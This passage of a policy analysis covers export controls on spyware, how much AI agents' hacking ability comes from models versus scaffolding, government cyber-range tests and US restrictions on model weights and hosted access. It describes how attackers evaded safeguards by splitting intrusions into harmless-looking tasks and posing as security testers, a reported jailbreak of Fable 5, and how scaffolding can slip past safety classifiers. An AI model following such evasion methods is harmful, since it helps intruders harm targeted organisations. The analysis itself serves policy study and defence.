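The United States targeted particular companies. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List, after many reports that customers had misused its spyware. *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* (2022) explains that the listing prohibits exports from the United States to NSO. The department can grant exceptions, but Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reports that the department refuses them by default. The listing restricts what NSO can buy from American suppliers, but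 Israel still decides where NSO can sell. The United States could list NSO without defining spyware or getting any other country to agree.

NSO has tried hard to get off the list. Tech Policy Press' *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump* reports that it spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying from 2020 to 2024. It later hired David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, who promised to help rebuild its American business. The listing evidently hurt the company, but abuse of its spyware continued. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Biden Administration Should Continue Rebuffing NSO Group's Latest Lobbying Efforts* quotes a senior US official saying that reports of misuse had "continued unabated". Researchers also found Pegasus on the phone of Galina Timchenko, who runs the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. American investors still took over NSO while it was listed,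 according to heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*.

A private lawsuit may have threatened NSO more than the listing did. WhatsApp sued NSO for using WhatsApp to infect phones, and in 2025 a US court permanently banned NSO from doing so. NSO argued that the ban could cause "irreparable, potentially existential" harm, according to Starks's *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work* (2025). NSO had a reason to exaggerate, because it was asking the court to suspend the ban during its appeal. The judge refused in December 2025. Six months later, WhatsApp accused NSO of targeting its users again and said it would ask the court to hold NSO in contempt, according to Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026).

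A government can quickly impose measures against named companies and people, but it can also drop them quickly. In December 2025 the Trump administration lifted US Treasury sanctions on three executives of Intellexa, a rival of NSO, according to Villpress' *NSO Group's 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism*. A named company can also re-form under another name. The Atlantic Council recommends tracking founders, subsidiaries and investors, because spyware staff often reappear at new firms.

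Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get governments to agree on how they should regulate, buy and use commercial hacking tools. It produced a voluntary code of practice for states in 2025. The code covers buying and using the tools, which Wassenaar does not. Korzak sees the process as a sign of renewed political interest. There is no clear evidence that the process has stopped a sale or changed how a government uses spyware.

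### Can controls on software work at all?

After the United States lifted its June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models, several commentators argued that export controls on software are futile. Michael Aaron Cody argued in Foreign Policy In Focus that governments can restrict chips and the machines that make them because they are heavy and few companies produce them, whereas anyone can send a software file abroad in seconds.

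Cody's main precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann for distributing a program that encrypted email. By 1996 it had moved most commercial encryption to Commerce Department controls. Cody says it did so because officials realised they could not contain published mathematics.

The government failed to stop strong encryption from spreading, but its controls did affect what many foreign customers received. While the strict rules lasted, American companies sold deliberately weakened versions of their products abroad. The controls did not end in 1996, since US exporters of some encryption products still rely on the ENC exception. The precedent is a good argument against trying to contain software that is already public and in demand worldwide, but a weaker one against trying to contain software that a few companies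 keep private.

Government spyware is closer to the second kind. Most of the failures described above had little to do with how easily files cross borders. Italian officials knowingly approved the countries Hacking Team could sell to. Polish officials reviewed the sale to Rwanda and saw no problem. The Wassenaar members had no power over Israeli licences. FinFisher fits Cody's argument better, because the company allegedly exported its software without telling the licensing office.

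An export control can be worth having even if it only delays a sale, so the spread of intrusion software doesn't prove that controls "never work." A government that gets its spyware six months late may not have it in time for an election or a wave of protests. Hacking Team's complaint about case-by-case licensing suggests that such delays can also hurt a vendor, but nobody has published figures on how long the controls held up sales. The EU's 33 refusals in 2023 and 2024 probably prevented some sales, although a rejected customer could have gone to another vendor.

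The controls also raised costs, though probably not by enough to drive a successful vendor out of business. NSO's known lobbying spending averages about $1.5 million a year, and FinFisher's contract with Turkey alone was worth more than three times that. Smaller vendors may find it harder to pay for lawyers and foreign subsidiaries.

The evidence is strongest that the controls created legal liability and records. The licence requirement gave German prosecutors a licensing offence to charge and allowed Human Rights Watch to request Poland's file on Rwanda. Neither helped the people the spyware had already targeted. Records also do little to restrain a licensing office if nobody outside it can read them, and the governments of Europe's largest exporters did not make theirs public.

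## How much of an agent's capability lies in weights, scaffolding and tools

A rule on one part of an AI agent will achieve little if that part adds little to what the agent can do. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques for improving a model after training, including scaffolding and tool use, and estimated that most of them raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A limit based on training compute would miss such gains.

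Researchers have since tested the question directly on much stronger models. Better scaffolding can add more than ten percentage points to a weaker model's score on software tasks, but it often adds much less to a stronger model's. The clearest jumps in performance on hacking tasks have come from new models.

### Changing one part at a time

Researchers measure what scaffolding adds by giving one model the same tasks under two scaffolds, which they often call "harnesses", and what the model adds by keeping the scaffold and swapping the model. Most of these comparisons use software repair tasks. The agent gets a real program and a description of a bug, and it succeeds if its corrected code passes tests it has not seen.

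Scores for models released in 2025 made scaffolding look decisive. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a leaderboard for agents, on a short version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-agent, a scaffold built for such repairs, but only 34% with a general-purpose one. GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12%. Changing the scaffold shifted each model's score by 34 percentage points, while changing the model shifted the score by 22 under either scaffold.

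The gap is smaller when all the scaffolds suit the task. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports scores of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 under three scaffolds, although the range mixes two versions of the model. Upgrading the model from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. The survey also found that elaborate scaffolds did not reliably beat simple ones.

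In a more controlled comparison, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 repair tasks under three scaffolds. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
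|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold changed the two stronger models' scores by less than two points, but it changed Inkling's by 7.5. Across all the runs, the model explained about 2.7% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, and the scaffold explained 0.3%. The scaffold had more effect on how many tokens the agents used (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent.

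These percentages probably understate how much the model and the scaffold can each contribute, because the agents solved nearly every task and left little room for a better model or scaffold to help. All three scaffolds also gave the model a working command line, so the experiment compared usable scaffolds and did not test a model without one.

Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent must write a whole program from scratch. Qwen3.7-Max, an open-weight model according to the study, scored 42.9 with mini-SWE-agent and 52.3 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The same change raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45.1 to 52.8.

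Hu and colleagues also added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Four tools for finding, reading and changing files raised Qwen's score by 4.6 points. An agent can already do all of this from a command line, so the gain came from making the work easier. Specialised helper agents, which studied how the target program behaved and checked the new program against it, raised the score by 5.9 points. Compressing the record of earlier steps lowered it by 4.9 points, apparently because the agent lost details it needed later.

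### Why the contributions do not add up

We can't attribute a fixed percentage of an agent's ability to its scaffolding, as four scores that Hu and colleagues took from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard show. The scores cover two scaffolds, of which OpenHands is the more elaborate.

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 70.4% |

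Compared with the weaker model on the simpler scaffold, upgrading only the model adds 12.1 points and upgrading only the scaffold adds 13.6. Upgrading both adds 17.6 points, bringing the score to 70.4%. If the two gains were independent, upgrading both would add 25.7 points, for a score of 78.5%. The gains overlap, probably because the stronger model can solve some tasks without OpenHands that the weaker one could solve only with it.

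Scaffolding accounts for 13.6 of the 17.6 points (77%) if it is upgraded before the model, but only 5.5 points (31%) if it is upgraded after. The average of the two shares is 54%, but that figure does not describe what any particular user would gain or lose.

A regulator would do better to ask how much capability a rule would take away. If a rule barred people from using OpenHands and left them with mini-SWE-agent, someone with Claude 4 Sonnet would lose 5.5 points and someone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet would lose 13.6. If a rule instead withheld the newer model, an OpenHands user would lose only 4.0 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with OpenHands outscores Claude 4 Sonnet with mini-SWE-agent, so in this example good scaffolding could fully make up for losing the better model.

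The contributions of the model and the scaffold do not always overlap. In the HAL results, the scaffold added 34 points with either model, so the two effects add. On ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues found that only the most advanced models consistently did better with a complex scaffold. Weaker models could not make good use of the extra features. A government therefore can't assume that the value of scaffolding measured on one model and one kind of task applies to others.

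### Newer models on the same cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. For *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, it tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One range was a company network on which a complete attack took 32 steps. According to LLM Pentest Papers, a site that summarises research on AI hacking, the models ran in a simple agent loop with standard penetration-testing tools and faced no active defenders.

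With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6. Because the budget was the same and the scaffolding was simple, most of this increase probably came from the models. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator, so an attacker who cannot write better scaffolding can still pay for longer runs.

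In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The AI Security Institute reported that the model completed an average of 22 steps in a 32-step test, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

That network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had planted a way in. The institute then spent five months building a range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two new OpenAI models had broken into it without human help, while an older one had failed. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

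| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July. The change from no successes to success in every completed run is much larger than any effect of scaffolding in the software studies. But the test did not fully isolate the effect of the weights. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, and prompts are part of the scaffolding.

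The conditions also favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network, and a configuration error gave the agents more internal access than intended. A member of the public using the released version against a defended company would probably do much worse.

The new models also built or repaired their own tools during the attack, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. They had no internet access, so they could not download what they lacked. If a model can write a missing tool, withholding that tool from its users removes less capability than it would have with an older model.

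In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar improvement on real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard challenges it rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group.

Even these scores depend on scaffolding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of whichever scaffold worked best. This gives a better estimate of what a well-equipped attacker could do, but doesn't show how much worse the same model would do with a poor scaffold.

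Developers may get such improvements without training a model specifically for hacking. The institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A "specially designed" test would probably miss general-purpose models, even though some of them may be among the most capable at hacking.

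### Strong results from weaker models

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding security flaws, disputed the importance of having the best model. After Anthropic published examples of flaws that Mythos Preview had found, Fort gave the relevant code to small, cheap open-weight models and reported the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. The models "recovered much of the same analysis", and Fort concluded that a company's advantage lies in the system around the model.

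AI Beat (2026) reports that AISLE tested eight models, the smallest of which had 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and cost $0.11 per million tokens. All eight identified the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. This is good evidence that small models can recognise a serious flaw when given the code that contains it.

The small models had an easier task than Mythos Preview, because AISLE had already isolated the relevant code. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the small models' task to telling a needle from a single straw. The commenter also pointed out that the models correctly flagged a flaw in 18 of 18 cases but raised a false alarm in 12 of 18.

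That rate of false alarms would be a serious problem in a full search. In a program with 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, a model with those error rates would flag the flawed function and about 666 sound ones, and someone would have to check them all.

Scaffolding can do some of this work by dividing a program into pieces, sending each piece to a cheap model and running a test to see whether each supposed flaw is real. Anthropic also used scaffolding for its own search, and reported that about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on another operating system, OpenBSD, cost under $20,000 in total. However, someone or something still has to write a test that triggers the flaw, and a small model's ability to recognise a flaw in isolated code does not show that it can write such a test. A fair comparison would give Mythos Preview and the small models the same full program, scaffold and budget.

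AISLE later pointed to its record of flaws that software maintainers had confirmed. It said a University of California, Berkeley, scoreboard ranked it first in three of eight categories, ahead of every leading AI developer. Confirmed flaws in real programs are more convincing than answers about selected pieces of code. But they reflect all the company's resources, including its staff, so they don't show how far scaffolding alone can raise a small model's performance.

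Evidence from a less commercial setting comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest and held the final in August 2025. It reported that the finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and patched 43 of them, and that they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The teams combined the language models of the time with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs until it fails.

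The contest shows that good engineering could already get useful security work out of those models, which were much weaker than Mythos Preview. It cannot show how much each part contributed, because each team chose its models and built its scaffolding as one system. The finalists open-sourced their systems, so anyone can try one with a newer model.

Companies that use such systems told CyberScoop that the infrastructure around a model was becoming more important than the model. They have a commercial interest in saying so, since many of them sell that infrastructure. Their argument is strongest for defence, because an agent that can read a company's code, settings and logs has information that no model learned in training. A newer model without that access could easily do worse.

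### An espionage campaign with ordinary tools

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people selected the targets and made a few important decisions during each operation. LLM Pentest Papers cites the campaign as a sign that AI agents are already carrying out real attacks.

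The group relied mostly on open-source security tools. It connected them to the coding agent, split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told the model it was helping with legitimate security testing. Little of this required unusual software, but the operators had to know how to organise an intrusion.

Anthropic could not take back the tools, but it could close the group's accounts because the model ran on a hosted service. The model's mistakes also limited the operation. Its output sometimes overstated its findings or included login details that did not work, so people had to check the results. A more reliable model would have needed less checking.

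This is one developer's account of the misuse of its own product. No one repeated the campaign with a different model or scaffold, so the account cannot show how much the model, scaffold and tools each contributed to the campaign's success. It does show that attackers could turn an ordinary coding agent and existing tools into a working intrusion system with a model already on sale in 2025.

### Which part is the bottleneck, and for whom

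The evidence suggests that the model is the main limit for most inexperienced attackers. They may not be able to write good scaffolding, but they can use a finished coding agent or a free framework. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes how far agents can reduce the need for expertise. A novice still needs a model that is capable enough for the attack and will not refuse to help.

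Expert teams are better able to compensate for a weaker model because they can narrow the search, choose suitable tools and discard false alarms. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA argues that the American advantage in hacking comes from "the skill of US forces in using the tools". That is plausible for familiar kinds of attack. The Zero Energy results suggest that the model may matter more when a network is well secured and the attacker has to invent a new way in. However, the institute did not test whether an expert team using GPT-5.6 Sol could have succeeded.

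Scaffolding probably matters most to people with some skill who cannot get the leading models. They may have to use open-weight models, and the software studies found some of the largest gains from scaffolding in models below the top level. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models had narrowed their lag on cyber tasks from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, but warned that this narrowing did not predict whether they would match the later jump by Mythos Preview. Good scaffolding could help people using open-weight models narrow the remaining gap, though nobody has measured by how much.

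For defenders, finding a flaw is of little use unless the agent can reach the affected system and someone can approve the repair. Many companies are therefore likely to be limited by tool integrations, internal data and staff time, even if they can use the best available model.

Attackers seem to be increasingly limited by the model rather than the scaffolding, at least on routine tasks. On software repair, Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest. But complex scaffolding helped the newest models most when they had to write whole programs. Attacking an unfamiliar network may be more like that open-ended work than like fixing a known bug. Researchers could test this by running GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy under several scaffolds, with the same budget for each.

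## Controls on model weights and model access

The United States has twice tried to control AI models directly. In January 2025 it put the weights of the most advanced private models on its control list, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models. It never enforced the listing and lifted the order after 18 days, so we can't learn much about long-term effects from either. Comparing them is still useful because the listing applied to a file and the order applied to a service.

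### The 2025 entry on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips. It also created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. The E in 4E091 stands for technology, so the Bureau classed weights as know-how, not software.

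The Bureau chose weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's basic design and supporting code, and a competitor can reverse-engineer these more easily than it can train new weights. A thief who copies the weights can immediately send them anywhere in the world. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, but companies based in 18 partner countries could use a licence exception. Companies that bought chips under the same exception had to certify that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model covered by 4E091.

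In their notice, the drafters mentioned that AI agents could let laypeople write code or use scientific tools that once required specialist skills. However, the rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API, which lets one program call another. A foreign customer could have kept using the most capable American model while its weights stayed in a guarded data centre. The rule would therefore not have hindered the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, because the attackers used Claude Code over the internet and never had the weights.

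The Bureau also exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, in line with its general practice on published material. As with the exemption for conference papers on exploits, the odd result is that a developer can avoid the licence requirement by giving the item to everyone. Few companies would publish their best model for that reason alone, because the weights are valuable. The exemption mattered more for buyers, because a foreign company that could not get a licence for private weights could still download the best public ones. The control could therefore deny it only whatever advantage the private weights had over the public ones.

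### Present legal status

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the new rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But it left the rule's text in the regulations for another 18 months.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect (Pillsbury, 2026). The old rule was still legally in force, although officials had promised not to enforce it. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it because the government has five years to pursue violations.

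A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed 4E091, the only entry for AI model weights on the US control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Controls that do not depend on the list, such as embargoes and end-use controls, can still apply to model weights.

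### What the threshold would have caught

A compute threshold avoids the worst problem with the 2013 definition of intrusion software, which depended on what a program's makers had intended. Nobody has to decide whether a model "defeats" a protection or merely interacts with one. A developer can count the operations in a training run and usually knows the approximate total before the run begins.

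The number of training operations is a weak guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. If 4E091 had still been in force, Anthropic could have exported the weights of most of that year's models without a licence under that entry.

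*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong after the disclosure, reported a clarification that the figure included the later stages of training, and called the news "really bad" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covered only "most" models, and that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have used more than 10^26 operations, while some models in the Opus line probably used less. If Nesov is right about both, the threshold would have picked out the two models that worried the government in June but missed Opus 4.6, which on average got halfway through the AI Security Institute's simulated attack.

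A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. Nesov considered a case in which Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods were three times as efficient. A developer could then train an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, exactly the threshold. Another threefold improvement would reduce this to about 3.3 × 10^25, and the rule would no longer cover a model as capable as Fable 5.

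Officials would have trouble checking a developer's figures from outside. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but lowered the estimate after Kaplan's article. Part of the uncertainty is about what to count, because developers can do the arithmetic at different precisions and chips perform low-precision operations faster. A rule therefore has to specify whether every operation counts equally.

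California uses the same threshold in its law on advanced AI models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. The law requires a state agency to report each year, starting in 2027, to help decide whether the thresholds need changing. Regular reviews would let officials lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but a lower threshold would also cover more models with no unusual ability to do harm.

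Kaplan's article mainly discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed as one basis for limits on AI development. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects the result of training rather than the computation used, so developers could not avoid a limit by training more efficiently. However, it does not account for scaffolding or for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems. Both are serious omissions for a rule on agents.

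### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. That Friday, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model.

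The government has not published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly issued it. The act lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent many such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to bar all foreigners from a product.

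If that is the basis, the department used a power concerning weapons of mass destruction to address a reported hacking problem, and it has not explained the connection. A letter of this kind also needs no list entry, definition or agreement with other countries, so the government could act within three days of the models' release, whereas the intrusion-software rule took almost eight years. But nobody outside the government could check its reasoning or learn which other models might be next.

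Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

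### Both sides' reasons

The government has given little public explanation. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent weeks with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to secure "alignment" across the government. Bove (2026), reporting in Fortune, took this to mean alignment with US interests. Either way, Lutnick did not explain in the post what the danger was or what would count as fixing it. He also used the word "approve," although no published rule required Anthropic to get approval before releasing a model.

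One could make a better case for the order than the government has. Fable 5 was safe for general use only if its safeguards held, because Anthropic described the version without them as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A report that someone had bypassed the safeguards could have been an early sign of a much wider failure. Officials may have preferred to stop access first and study the report afterwards.

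Anthropic replied that the bypass was minor. When it gave the same tasks to other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. An order to an American company could not affect a Chinese model, so a foreign attacker could still get that demonstration.

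This is strong evidence that the reported results were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the method, since the tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Wording that works for easy flaws might also work for ones that only Fable 5 can find. Anthropic wrote that no one had yet found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but it expected people to find more jailbreaks of some kind.

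Just Security mentions that some observers suspected the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. Without a published reason for the order, neither Anthropic nor the government can settle whether that suspicion is correct. An order that applied a stated test to every developer would have been easier to defend.

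### A request to read code and fix it

Anthropic said the disputed technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The security engineer with the faulty upload feature made the same request, and the agent had to write an attack to test its repair. The 2013 definition covered defensive tools along with hacking tools, and the government's 2026 objection similarly concerned a model's answer to a request that defenders make every day.

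Hosted access lets the developer see each request, which licensing offices never could. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the exchange and block what looks dangerous. Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities, so Fable 5's classifiers block requests to find them. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin", so that a user who gets slightly past the block still gets nothing harmful.

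After the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more ordinary coding and debugging. The system passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. For these flaws, the change therefore inconvenienced legitimate users without withholding much from an attacker. The classifier may be more useful against requests that Opus 4.8 cannot handle.

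Scaffolding makes misuse harder for classifiers to detect. A single request typed by a person reveals a good deal about its purpose, but an agent's scaffolding can divide a job into dozens of requests that each look harmless, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. A developer can respond by looking for patterns across an account's activity, as Anthropic does, but usually only after the requests have gone through.

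### Why hosted access fits badly with "export"

Export law covers items that move to another country or person, but when a customer in France uses a model on an American server, only text crosses the border.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the export regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a similar position on software. If a company hosts a program in the United States and foreigners use it remotely, there is no export as long as they cannot download it and do not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

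That position suits an accounting program better than an AI agent, because some of a model's answers could be exports even if using the model is not. The condition about code presumably refers to the hosted program's own code, but a coding agent's entire output may be code it has just written. A model might also write an explanation of an unpublished exploitation method, which would be controlled know-how if an American engineer sent it to the same customer.

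The rule on deemed exports also doesn't clearly support the June order, because an engineer from Brazil who types a question to Fable 5 in Boston never sees its weights or source code. The order treated using the model as if it were possessing it, which may be sensible for security but goes well beyond the Bureau's earlier advice.

In November 2026, the Bureau restricted remote access by attaching a new control to chips, which do cross borders. It therefore didn't have to call remote access an export. An exporter needs a licence to ship certain advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The licence requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later.

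This works for rented computing power because a customer needs many chips to train a large model. The threshold is 12 million on the Bureau's scale of processing performance, equivalent to 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 each. An attacker who uses someone else's finished model needs far less computing power, as the low cost of the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy runs suggests, so a rule on large-scale computing would not reveal the attack.

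### How the order reached agents

The June order could affect scaffolding even without mentioning it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that their duties might extend beyond people who logged in to Anthropic's website, and that they might also have to block API calls, internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that sent text or code to the two models.

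Suppose the company with the upload flaw had built its agent on Fable 5. The scaffolding connects to Anthropic with the company's account key, so Anthropic cannot tell which employee is making a request. The engineer might be American and the colleague who reviews the repair Brazilian. The agent might also run automatically every night and send its findings to a team in three countries. To comply with an order that depends on nationality, the company would have to trace who can trigger the agent and who can see its output.

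The company might not know it was using Fable 5. Some software switches automatically to a developer's newest model, and some falls back on another model when the first is unavailable. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised companies to check these settings and any outside suppliers that might still be routing requests to a suspended model. It also pointed out that foreign staff could use a model indirectly, through a sales platform or a coding tool.

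Because Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, its customers did not have to solve these problems in June. Agents built on Fable 5 either stopped or continued with a weaker model such as Opus 4.8. The shutdown changed what thousands of different agents could do while leaving their scaffolding (the prompts, loops and tools) intact, and no rule on agent frameworks could have done that as quickly.

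### Cutting off a service and recalling a file

A government that controls access deals with only a handful of companies, since few can train a leading model. It can restrict access quickly, and the company can restore it just as quickly. Neither was possible once a vendor had installed spyware on a customer's own servers.

| | 2025 entry on weights | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Private weights from training runs of at least 10^26 operations | Use of two named models |
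| Foreign customers using a hosted model | No new restriction | No access |
| Downloadable models | Exempt | Not affected |
| Public text | Yes | No |
| What happened | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 | Lifted after 18 days |

The same features make mistakes more damaging. On 12 June every customer lost access to the two models at once, including the partners who were using Mythos 5 to protect their systems. Officials had published the 2015 draft rule for comment and dropped it after objections, whereas Anthropic's customers had no chance to object. An order could be narrower if developers checked who their users were beforehand, because they could then cut off only some of them.

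Access controls don't work for downloadable weights. A developer that has published a model can take down its own copy, but it cannot delete other people's copies or stop them from removing the safeguards. A government can therefore only intervene before publication. Weights would at least be easy to define in a regulation, since they are a particular file from a particular developer, whereas exploits and debugging tools overlap. The United States could also change its export-control exemption for published material, which already excludes some encryption software and firearm files. But other governments would have to agree, or developers in their countries would keep publishing.

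Controls on access can therefore keep a capability from the public only until an open-weight model matches it. If open-weight models trail the leading hosted models by six months, controlling the hosted models gives defenders at most about six months to find and repair flaws before attackers can freely use an equally capable model. That delay could help considerably if defenders have access during that time. An order that also shuts defenders out, as the June order did for two weeks, wastes part of the delay.

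### Testing the model with its scaffolding

A rule on models can take scaffolding into account if it is based on how models perform in tests. The choice of scaffold for those tests then becomes part of the rule. Suppose a regulator restricted any model that solved at least 60% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% with a simple scaffold and 66.4% with a more elaborate one, so whether its weights were restricted would depend on the scaffold used in the test.

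The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the most capable models to test them in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities. Testers should match the skill that people trying to misuse the model could realistically have, and how developers expect people to use the model, including equivalent scaffolding and tools.

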